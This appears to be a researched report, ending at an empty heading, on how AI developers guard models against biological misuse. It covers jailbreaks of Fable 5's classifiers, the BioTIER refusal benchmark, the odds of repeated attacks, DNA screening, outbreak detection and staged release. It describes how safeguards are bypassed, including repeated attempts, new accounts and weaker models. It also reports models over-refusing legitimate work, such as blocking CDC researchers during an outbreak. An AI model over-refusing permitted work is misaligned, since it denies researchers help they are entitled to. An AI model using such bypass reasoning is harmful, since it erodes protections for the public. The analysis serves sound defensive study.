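Anthropic repaired Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within three weeks of the model's release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past them and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government responded to their report by barring foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had lifted its restrictions.

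Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work that much weaker models could also do, but acknowledges that the new classifier interrupts harmless programming more often. The repair took less than three weeks, with the technique already known and the company under great pressure to act quickly. Smaller changes can be faster, since every user of a hosted model gets the new safeguard at once. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' refusal scores change from day to day.

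How much a repair achieves depends on what the model has already provided. If it has written a software exploit, the software's owner can make the exploit useless by patching the flaw. But a user who has learned from the model how to get past an obstacle in making a pathogen can keep the explanation and pass it on, and it will work just as well next year because human bodies will have the same weakness. Banning the account stops that user's next question but doesn't affect the earlier answers. For anyone who already has the information, the exposure window lasts until defences outside the model improve.

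A repair also fixes only the weakness that somebody found. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. Both expert testers and ordinary users have obtained restricted answers from protected models, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) and The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

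### Effort and delay

Since every safeguard can fail, an assessor has to judge how much a failure would cost an attacker and what the attacker would gain. Anthropic divides bypasses, often called *jailbreaks*, into three kinds. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin, a narrow one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company has started to draft a common scale that scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

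- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and how many retries it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

Anthropic drew up these criteria for cyberattacks, and they need some adjustment for biology. A jailbreak that only a few people could find is a smaller problem in cybersecurity, where the developer may fix it before it spreads, than in biology, where a single capable user may be enough to cause the harm. On the other hand, even if a jailbreak works the first time, the user still has to do all the laboratory work.

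The most direct measure of effort is how many hours skilled testers need to defeat the safeguards. An assessor should also ask who the testers were. People who are good at defeating filters may know too little biology to recognise a valuable answer. A serious attacker would need both skills, so a fair test does too. Anthropic describes a successful jailbreak of its classifiers as "very costly and high-effort to produce" but doesn't say how many hours one takes. At the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although expert testers were still looking for one.

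Developers can underestimate how long a failure lasts because they tend to count from the day someone reports it, but the danger begins when an attacker first exploits it. If an attacker uses a jailbreak for 60 days before anyone notices, and the repair takes another 18, the failure lasts 78 days. Anthropic's filtering of its contractors' exchanges lapsed for 11 months. Better detection would have shortened that lapse far more than faster repair, since switching a filter back on should be quick.

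### BioTIER, a test of both errors

A safeguard fails when it lets a model answer a dangerous request or makes it refuse a harmless one. A model that refused every question would never make the first error but would be useless to biologists, so a high refusal rate means little without a measure of wrongful refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the test's 542 prompts by hand, in three sets.

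| Set | Prompts | Content | Expected response to the general public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Useful research with notable potential for misuse | Refuse, but answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions close to risky topics | Answer |

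The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models from ten developers, ten times per model. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each response contained what the prompt asked for. At least two of these judges were also among the 52 models tested. All three agreed about 96% of the time. A response that gave the information along with a warning counted as an answer. The judges did not assess whether the information was correct or usable, so the scores measure access to information, not uplift.

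The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, refusing about 34 of the 144. Its wrongful refusals were concentrated among questions close to risky topics, so it would refuse ordinary biology questions less often than this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives more balanced scores for its own model, which refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

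Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May and repeated the tests on 2 July with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The scores of three of the four models had changed by at least 12 percentage points, so a score from the day of release may soon be out of date. Gemini's improvement came with a new filter outside the model. The filter made none of Gemini's refusals in May and almost all of them in July. Over the same period, Gemini's results on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Developers can therefore sometimes make a system refuse more dangerous prompts without making it refuse more harmless ones, although the models that refused dangerous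 prompts most often also refused harmless ones most often.

BioTIER has important limits as a test of safeguards. Each prompt is a single question without follow-up, so the scores only measure how a model responds to a direct question. SecureBio, where most of the team works, plans to add tests of resistance to jailbreaks. The scores also depend on SecureBio's view of what the public should be able to learn. A developer that thinks dual-use research should be open to everyone would deliberately build a model that scores low. A low score also matters less for a weak model. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the dangerous prompts. The researchers attribute this to Anthropic concentrating its strongest protections on its most capable models.

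Two other tests examine whether models refuse for the right reasons. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue that a plain refusal rate ranks models wrongly. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, 141 in all. Within each set, the framing of the task stays the same and only the level of biological risk changes, so a model that responds to risk should treat the three prompts differently. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. LatchBio, a biology software company that helped write this second test, reports in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. If that result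 holds, these safeguards react more to sensitive-sounding subjects than to actual danger.

### Many attempts

RAND's observation that a biological attacker can keep trying also applies to safeguards. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time someone tries to get a restricted answer, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that it blocks a single attempt is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it blocks all of *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

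1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Failure rate per attempt (*p*) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts is more likely than not to have failed at least once by the 69th. It would need a failure rate ten times lower to have the same chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts as it now has of stopping all of 100.

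Real attempts are not independent. A classifier could have an average failure rate of 1% because it always misses one topic in a hundred and always catches the rest. Somebody asking about the missed topic gets an answer on the first attempt, while somebody asking about any other topic never gets one. The formula, which assumes independence, gives both of them a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts, when the true chances are 100% and 0%.

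BioTIER found a milder version of this pattern. A single theme, unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme. An assessor who sees only an average of 95% would miss a topic on which the public has almost unrestricted access.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. If the failures of the four models in July had been unrelated, an attacker who tried all four could have expected answers to about 75% of the dangerous prompts. The actual figure was around 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered no dangerous prompt that the other three all refused.

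Real attackers learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed. But they usually need more than one restricted answer, which lowers their overall chance of success. Someone who needs five answers and has a 63% chance of getting each one has a 10% chance of getting all five, if the outcomes are independent.

Monitoring can end an attacker's series of attempts. Suppose the safeguard fails on 1% of attempts and the developer has a 5% chance of banning the account after each blocked one. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success and a 4.95% chance of ending in a ban. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 4.95), or about 17%. Without monitoring, it was 63% after 100 attempts and still rising.

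That protection weakens if the attacker can open new accounts. With five accounts, the chance of at least one success returns to about 60%, unless the developer can link the accounts or checks who is opening them. Monitoring also does little against someone whose first attempt succeeds, beyond limiting their follow-up questions.

An attacker can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts in at least four out of ten runs, and adding the answers of five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio estimates that the most capable open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A strict safeguard on one model therefore mainly prevents misuse of abilities that more permissive models lack.

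### The cost to legitimate work

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. It said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Precision is difficult because beneficial and harmful work can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

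Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests, because nearly all requests are harmless. If one biology request in 10,000 were dangerous, a filter that wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless ones would block about 200 harmless requests for every dangerous one it received.

Some of those requests come from people working on public defences. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web doesn't report what they had asked or how long the block lasted. The outbreak was probably the one on a cruise ship that spring. Batschke and Montoya Bryan (2026) report 13 likely cases and three deaths from it in *Tools to fight hantavirus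 show promise despite limited funding*. Doctors had no treatment or vaccine for the virus. In such an emergency, a wrongful refusal can prolong the kind of response that safeguards are meant to make less necessary.

Another researcher, who answered the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, complains in *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* that safeguards restricted the design work. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer and Wintermute co-author, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his daily experience with the leading models in May 2026 was "one of frustration". These are individual accounts from people who wanted fewer restrictions, but BioTIER's results for the strictest Claude models suggest that the problem is real near the boundary of risky topics.

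OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that its models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its biology restrictions in August after researchers complained. Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules with advice from internal and outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the change reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%.

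Most of the benefit goes to doctors and to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic accepts that professional researchers cannot yet use it for much of their work. It intends to give them access through programmes that check who they are. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish a miss rate alongside the 85%, so outsiders can't tell whether dangerous answers became easier to get.

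## Strengthening defences outside the model

Someone who gets a dangerous answer past a model's safeguards still has to obtain DNA and turn it into a working pathogen, and the pathogen still has to spread. DNA suppliers, health agencies and building owners can make each of these steps harder, whichever model the attacker used. Most of these defences take much longer to build than a filter, so a head start of a few months is enough time for only part of the work.

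### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, puts these defences in order. Delaying means keeping the knowledge and materials for a pandemic pathogen from people who would misuse them. Detecting means noticing a new pathogen while few people are infected. Defending means stopping nearly all infections while food, water, power, policing and healthcare keep running.

Esvelt does not expect delay to last. He predicted in 2022 that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic on their own, if researchers kept trying to identify viruses that could cause one and publishing the results. He values delay because it gives governments time to build the other two parts of his plan. He co-founded SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on screening DNA orders, so he has a professional stake in some of the measures he recommends.

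In the table, "years" is a rough judgement. It fits the warning from RAND (2026) that some of the safeguards in its strategy will take years to build, test and put into use. The entries dated 2022 are Esvelt's, and equipment and lamps may have improved since then.

| Defence | What it stops | Time to build | Does it work on unknown pathogens? | Latest position, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Attackers buying dangerous DNA | Months to years for a software repair; 11 months to phase in the new US policy | Partly, because programs recognise familiar sequences best | November 2026: the new US policy binds only buyers with federal life-science funding |
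| Early detection in wastewater and air | Unnoticed spread | Years for wide coverage | Yes, if laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample | August 2026: RAND recommends early warning as one of nine measures |
| Protective equipment | Infection of the people wearing it | Years to develop and stockpile better respirators | Yes, if the pathogen is airborne | 2022: even the best-prepared countries lacked enough for most key workers |
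| Indoor air cleaning, including far-ultraviolet light | Airborne spread inside buildings | Years, building by building | Yes, if the pathogen is airborne | 2022: lamps appeared harmless to people but needed more development |
| Vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures | Infection, or serious illness after it | Target of 100 days after identification; about 11 months for COVID-19 | Mostly not until scientists identify the pathogen | October 2026: Coller is still asking Congress for a permanent programme |

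### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and posts it. *Synthesis screening* means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. In a War on the Rocks article on AI-designed viruses, a bioengineer calls this the clearest place to intervene. A DNA order can point to a particular type of virus, whereas orders for the cells and enzymes an attacker would need reveal little, because laboratories all over the world buy them.

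Esvelt estimated that secure, universal screening could cut unauthorised access to dangerous DNA more than a hundredfold, but screening is not yet universal. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) describes the targets that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers. It wants 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to still be able to buy DNA cheaply and without much trouble.

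Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the DNA, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would have a 100% chance. Sentinel Bio therefore has a further target, *strategic ambiguity*, which means that public information should leave an attacker unsure which companies might let an order through.

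Ambiguity alone does little to stop an attacker who keeps trying. Using the same numbers, and if the suppliers' results are independent, the attacker's chance of success reaches 63% by the third supplier. A refusal without a report mostly sends the attacker to another supplier. If the first supplier to refuse the order tells the authorities, and they act quickly, the attacker may be stopped before a third attempt.

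### The closest parallel to a software patch

The screening programs are software too, and in 2023 researchers led by Microsoft found a serious flaw in them. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, was preparing for an October workshop on AI safety. He and two colleagues used AI to design new sequences for a known toxin and sent them to four DNA suppliers. Nearly all the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the team not to distribute its paper.

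The researchers privately alerted the makers of screening software and worked with them on patches. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), two years after the workshop, once the patches were in use. They reported that the unpatched tools could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins and that the patches greatly improved detection, especially of the versions most likely to work.

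After the update, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The first trial, in which nearly everything passed, covered a single toxin, so it isn't a proper baseline for that figure. The sequences were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the 3% that still passed would have produced a working protein.

This risk did well on the questions that separate patchable risks from others. Researchers found the weakness before any known attack, programmers could repair it, and suppliers could install the repair without persuading millions of people to act. But public disclosure took two years, whereas Anthropic usually gave software vendors 90 days in 2026. The delay was easier to justify here because the people who needed to act already knew about the weakness. In ordinary software, the users who have to install a patch usually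 learn about it from the public notice.

The repair restored one obstacle to making the toxin, but it did not make the toxin less harmful or recall any DNA that a supplier had already shipped. The next flaw may also be harder to find. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that the programs look for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which newly invented proteins would be dangerous remains a major challenge.

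Regulators are trying to screen DNA orders by what a sequence does rather than what it resembles. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that a US federal standard would make this change on 13 October 2026, but that the government had not yet issued its promised guidance on how to comply. Suppliers can routinely compare a sequence with a list, but working out the function of a new sequence is a research problem, which is one reason to check the customer as well.

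### Making screening compulsory

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the long US effort to screen synthetic DNA back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and private companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, but using it was voluntary.

In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and of orders for the equipment that makes them. The other signatories include Nobel laureates, national security specialists from both main parties and leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an announcement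 by one of the organisers.

DNA companies have a commercial reason to support a law requiring screening. A supplier that screens carefully pays for staff and software and sometimes turns away orders, while a competitor that skips the checks can charge less. A rule that applies to every supplier removes this disadvantage. AI companies also have an interest in such a law, because stronger screening of DNA orders reduces the harm that their own models could do.

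The main bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, was already before the Senate. Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on 29 January 2026. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says it would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests to check that the screening works. Fleetwood's critical account, *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, gives maximum penalties of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, and House members introduced their own bill on 31 August.

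Neither bill had passed by 12 November, when NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged Congress to combine them. Both will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next one.

The White House acted first, issuing a policy on 5 November that requires anyone receiving federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers and run all but the shortest orders through a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. With limited exceptions for offline use,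 these machines must not run any job that a verified program has not authorised.

NIST will test the programs and the suppliers itself instead of relying on their assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker is unlikely to be spending a federal grant, so the policy will protect the public mainly by changing how suppliers treat their other customers. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding.

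An attacker could also order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks US rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own screening. These measures still wouldn't cover suppliers that sell only in countries without rules. The War on the Rocks bioengineer suggests considering export controls on synthesis machines for states that don't introduce screening.

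### Noticing an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past all of this, the next defence is to detect the pathogen while few people are ill. A conventional laboratory test targets a particular pathogen, so it can miss a new one. *Untargeted sequencing* reads whatever genetic material is in a sample of sewage, or of air from a busy place such as an airport, so that analysts can find sequences that are becoming more common. Esvelt argues that this can reliably detect any biological threat that spreads exponentially, because its sequences become more common as it spreads.

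The method answers part of an objection in another War on the Rocks article, whose author warns that adversaries can design pathogens to evade surveillance built for natural ones. A designer can change the features that a targeted test looks for, but a pathogen that causes a pandemic has to multiply, and its genetic material multiplies with it. Analysts still have to pick out the sequence that is becoming more common from those of the many harmless microbes in the same sample.

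More sensitive monitoring gives an earlier warning, but with diminishing returns. Suppose infections double every week and a city's monitoring raises an alarm when one person in 1,000 is infected. A system ten times as sensitive would raise the alarm at one in 10,000, about 3.3 doublings, or 23 days, sooner. Another tenfold improvement would gain another 23 days. If each tenfold improvement requires reading roughly ten times as much genetic material, each extra 23 days of warning costs far more than the last.

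Those weeks shorten the part of the exposure window that begins after an attack. They are especially valuable when a disease takes a long time to make people ill. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, and monitoring for growth rather than symptoms might have revealed such a virus much sooner. But early warning is wasted if health agencies wait for certainty before acting or have nothing ready to distribute.

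### Protective equipment and clean air

Barriers work before anyone has identified the pathogen. A good respirator filters particles out of the air whether they carry influenza or a new pathogen. Esvelt gives priority to essential workers because a society can withstand a severe epidemic much better if people keep delivering food and running power stations. If those workers are too ill or frightened to work, the collapse of basic services could add to the deaths from the disease.

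He recommends powered respirators, which use a fan to push filtered air to the wearer, and wants them to be comfortable, durable and even stylish. Style matters because a respirator protects only while someone wears it. People also take respirators off to eat and sleep, and an infected worker can bring the disease home to a family with no protective equipment.

Air cleaning protects people without requiring them to do anything. Ventilation replaces stale air, and filters remove particles. *Far-ultraviolet light* (far-UVC) has a short wavelength that damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin. Esvelt reports that overhead lamps can reduce pathogens in the air and on surfaces by more than 90% in seconds, and that the light appears to be harmless to people. But governments would need good safety evidence before recommending the lamps everywhere, because whole populations would be exposed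 to the light for years.

A 90% reduction in a treated room does not mean a 90% reduction in infections. Epidemiologists measure spread by the *reproduction number*, the average number of people that each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks once the number falls below 1. Let the number be R₀ without any defences, let *s* be the share of infections that would happen in rooms with lamps, and assume that the lamps prevent 90% of those. The new number is:

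R = R₀ × (1 − 0.9*s*)

If R₀ is 3, lamps alone end the outbreak only if *s* is above 74%. That is hard to reach, because many infections happen at home, and two people talking face to face may infect each other before the light takes effect.

Suppose instead that lamps cover half of the infections, which reduces R from 3 to 1.65. If respirators and other precautions then prevent half of the remaining infections, R falls to about 0.83 and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would have been enough alone, so a defence that can't stop an epidemic by itself may still be worth building. This calculation assumes that the precautions work equally well everywhere.

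Someone has to pay for these measures before an emergency. Cleaner air would also reduce colds and influenza, so a school or office would benefit somewhat every winter, but a stockpile of respirators has no such everyday benefit. Barriers against airborne infection also do little against pathogens that spread through food, water or insects.

### Vaccines in 100 days

Medical countermeasures include vaccines, antibodies, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests. A broad antiviral may already be available when an outbreak starts, but the 100-day target for vaccines starts only when scientists identify the pathogen. Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins University, thinks a designed pathogen could have spread around the world by day 100.

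Coller expects that within a few years AI will cut the time needed to design a countermeasure to hours, so he concentrates on keeping capacity permanently ready for the slower stages that follow. Drug companies won't do this by themselves, because nobody will pay for a vaccine against a pathogen that doesn't exist. He therefore wants a programme written into law, so that it survives changes of government, with continuously maintained factories and support for several kinds of vaccine and drug technology.

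Coller also proposes an annual test in which the programme would receive the genome of a hypothetical virus and publish how long it took to produce a countermeasure. Without such a drill, nobody can check the 100-day target until a pandemic starts. A drill could measure design and production fairly well, but it could not fully measure a trial in patients or the public's willingness to be vaccinated, so a good result would still be optimistic. Coller co-founded an organisation that promotes mRNA medicines, which would benefit from this spending.

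### Many variants at once

Esvelt doubts that even fast vaccines would work against a capable attacker. A vaccine teaches the immune system to recognise particular parts of a pathogen, and changes to those parts can weaken its protection. In September 2026 he asked his colleagues to imagine an adversary who could use a model to design a thousand variants of a virus, each altered to escape immunity. Most would probably fail, but the adversary needs only one to work, and vaccine makers would have to prepare for whichever ones did.

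His example assumes that each design has at least a 0.1% chance of working. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of the thousand works is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If a model's designs were a tenth as likely to work, it would be about 10%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how good such models become, and Esvelt says that none yet meets his description. The argument also leaves out the laboratory work, which gets harder with every additional design.

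In 2022 he had already described a related problem that doesn't require anyone to design a new virus. If researchers published a list of natural viruses capable of causing pandemics, an attacker could release several at once in different airports. Vaccine makers would then have to try to develop several vaccines in the same 100 days, with the same factories and staff.

The bioengineer in War on the Rocks thinks the near-term danger is more familiar. The piece discusses a Stanford experiment that used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. Only about 5% of the designs were viable, and all of those were at least 92% identical to an existing virus. Building the viruses also took considerable skilled manual work. Based on this evidence, the bioengineer recommends preparing mainly for known viruses and controlling the supply of DNA.

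This case is persuasive about the laboratory work but less so about vaccines. A virus can be very similar to a known one and still escape much of the immunity to it. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus differed from the original in well under 1% of its genome, yet it infected large numbers of vaccinated people. But the vaccines still prevented many deaths from Omicron, so a vaccine that fails to stop the spread can be worth having. Esvelt's conclusion that vaccines would reliably fail holds only if the virus also escapes this partial protection.

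The two are also writing about different periods. The bioengineer is writing about current tools and expects them to improve, while Esvelt is writing about a model that somebody may build later. Even a government that accepted both accounts would have to choose now, because air cleaning and equipment take years to install. Steph Guerra of RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed, which suggests there is still time to do some of this work.

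Esvelt and the bioengineer agree more closely on DNA screening. Esvelt considers current screening far too weak, and the bioengineer relies on supply-chain controls that do not yet cover most of the market. Stronger screening would help whichever of them is right, and so would respirators and clean air, which work even when no one has recognised the virus.

### Matching defences to attackers

RAND's strategy of August 2026 starts from the attackers. It is designed for disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Its nine measures fall into four groups:

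1. Managing access to dangerous information and AI tools (three measures)
2. Keeping DNA and other materials from attackers, through screening of products and customers (one measure)
3. Detecting misuse early, by monitoring the use of AI models and sharing warning signs (two measures)
4. Warning of outbreaks, responding quickly and identifying the attacker, to deter attacks (three measures)

RAND's first two groups correspond to Esvelt's "delay". His "detect" means finding a pathogen that is already spreading, which RAND puts in its fourth group. RAND's third group covers finding a person who is still preparing an attack. RAND also treats public health as a deterrent, since an attack is less attractive if the victims can contain it.

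An individual with little money or training may give up when a model refuses to answer or a supplier refuses an order. A state weapons programme has its own experts and can make its own DNA, so RAND expects model safeguards alone to have little effect on it. However, states have something to lose and may hold back from an attack if they expect other governments to trace it to them.

Esvelt distinguishes states and extremists, who want to threaten or coerce others, from "zealots", who want mass death for its own sake and whom no threat of punishment will deter. Most zealots lack the skill for original research, but a few may have it. A graduate-trained virologist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo started its biological weapons programme in 1990. Someone like that might get past access controls and would not care about being identified. Strong public defences might still discourage such a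 person by making an attack seem likely to fail, though they might then choose another weapon.

Detecting misuse early is meant to catch attackers before they finish. An attacker might question several AI models, order DNA from more than one supplier and buy equipment elsewhere, so each company sees only ordinary activity. RAND wants a shared system for combining the warning signs. Suppose one customer in a million is planning an attack, and each of three independent signs is ten times as common among attackers as among other customers. A customer who shows all three has about a one in 1,000 chance of being an attacker.

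That is a large improvement, but 999 of every 1,000 people flagged would be innocent. Investigators would have to look into them without treating them as suspects, and companies would have to share information about their customers' research, some of it commercially valuable. RAND acknowledges that no company, agency or country can build such a system alone. It also finds that several of its measures stop working if the US acts without other countries.

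### Early access for biodefence teams

An unreleased model could help somewhat with most of these defences. Screening companies probably have the most to gain, because they can turn a finding directly into a software update. They could ask the model to look for ways past their programs, then fix any weaknesses it finds before anyone else can exploit them. Health agencies could use it in exercises to find where their plans fail, and vaccine developers could use it to look for designs that protect against a whole family of viruses.

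The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argued in July that US federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand them. It also called for agencies to share information about biological threats with developers, who need it to build useful safeguards. Governments hold much of this information, and a developer that has never seen the relevant intelligence may guard the wrong topics.

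Existing arrangements give early access mostly to people who test models. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its refusals removed, could get an order past a screening program. Screening companies need findings like this, but the assessment was meant to inform the developer. Anthropic also gives Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The Microsoft-led repair came closer to a biological counterpart of Project Glasswing, because the people who found the weakness and the people who could remove it worked together until the update was in use.

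A biodefence programme on the scale of Glasswing would need different partners and more time. A vaccine developer would need money for experiments to check the model's suggestions, and a health agency would need staff with time to use the model. The AI developer would also have to trust every partner with a less restricted model, since anyone who uses it to find a gap in a screening program also learns how to exploit that gap.

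## Restricting access, withholding a model or slowing development

Screening laws, clean air and vaccine factories take years to put in place, and a developer may have a dangerous model ready now. If outside defences will not be ready in time, it has five main options, listed here from the least restrictive to the most:

1. Release the model to everyone but limit what it will do in biology.
2. Offer its full biological abilities through *trusted access*, meaning only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.
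3. Start with a small group of users and widen access in stages.
4. Withhold the model from outsiders indefinitely.
5. Pause or slow the development of more capable models.

A developer can combine several of these, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

### One model with different safeguards

In June, Anthropic launched two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anybody could use Fable 5, but its classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Across all subjects, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The cyber defenders in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic planned the reverse for a small number of biologists, a version with the cybersecurity restrictions but without the biology and chemistry ones. A vaccine laboratory rarely needs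 to write software exploits, so it loses little from the cybersecurity restrictions, and they limit what someone who steals its password could do.

In earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it went further because well-funded groups might seek help with highly risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. They beat specialised protein models without special training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls well short of showing that a model could design a working pathogen.

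Releasing one model in two forms is risky mainly because only the filters separate them. Someone who defeats Fable 5's biology filters gets the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted scientists. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Its launch announcement gave no such figures for biology. If Anthropic had kept the whole model private, attackers would have had no public service to probe.

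Restricting one model can also become insufficient when a publicly available model gains the same ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the November release, reports that Opus 5.5, part of the line offered to the general public, scored 82.6% on a protein-design test with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which was available only to vetted users, scored 79.1%. Anthropic therefore has to keep biology filters on its ordinary models too, and its access programme for scientists covers the Opus and Sonnet lines as well as Mythos.

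### How trusted access works

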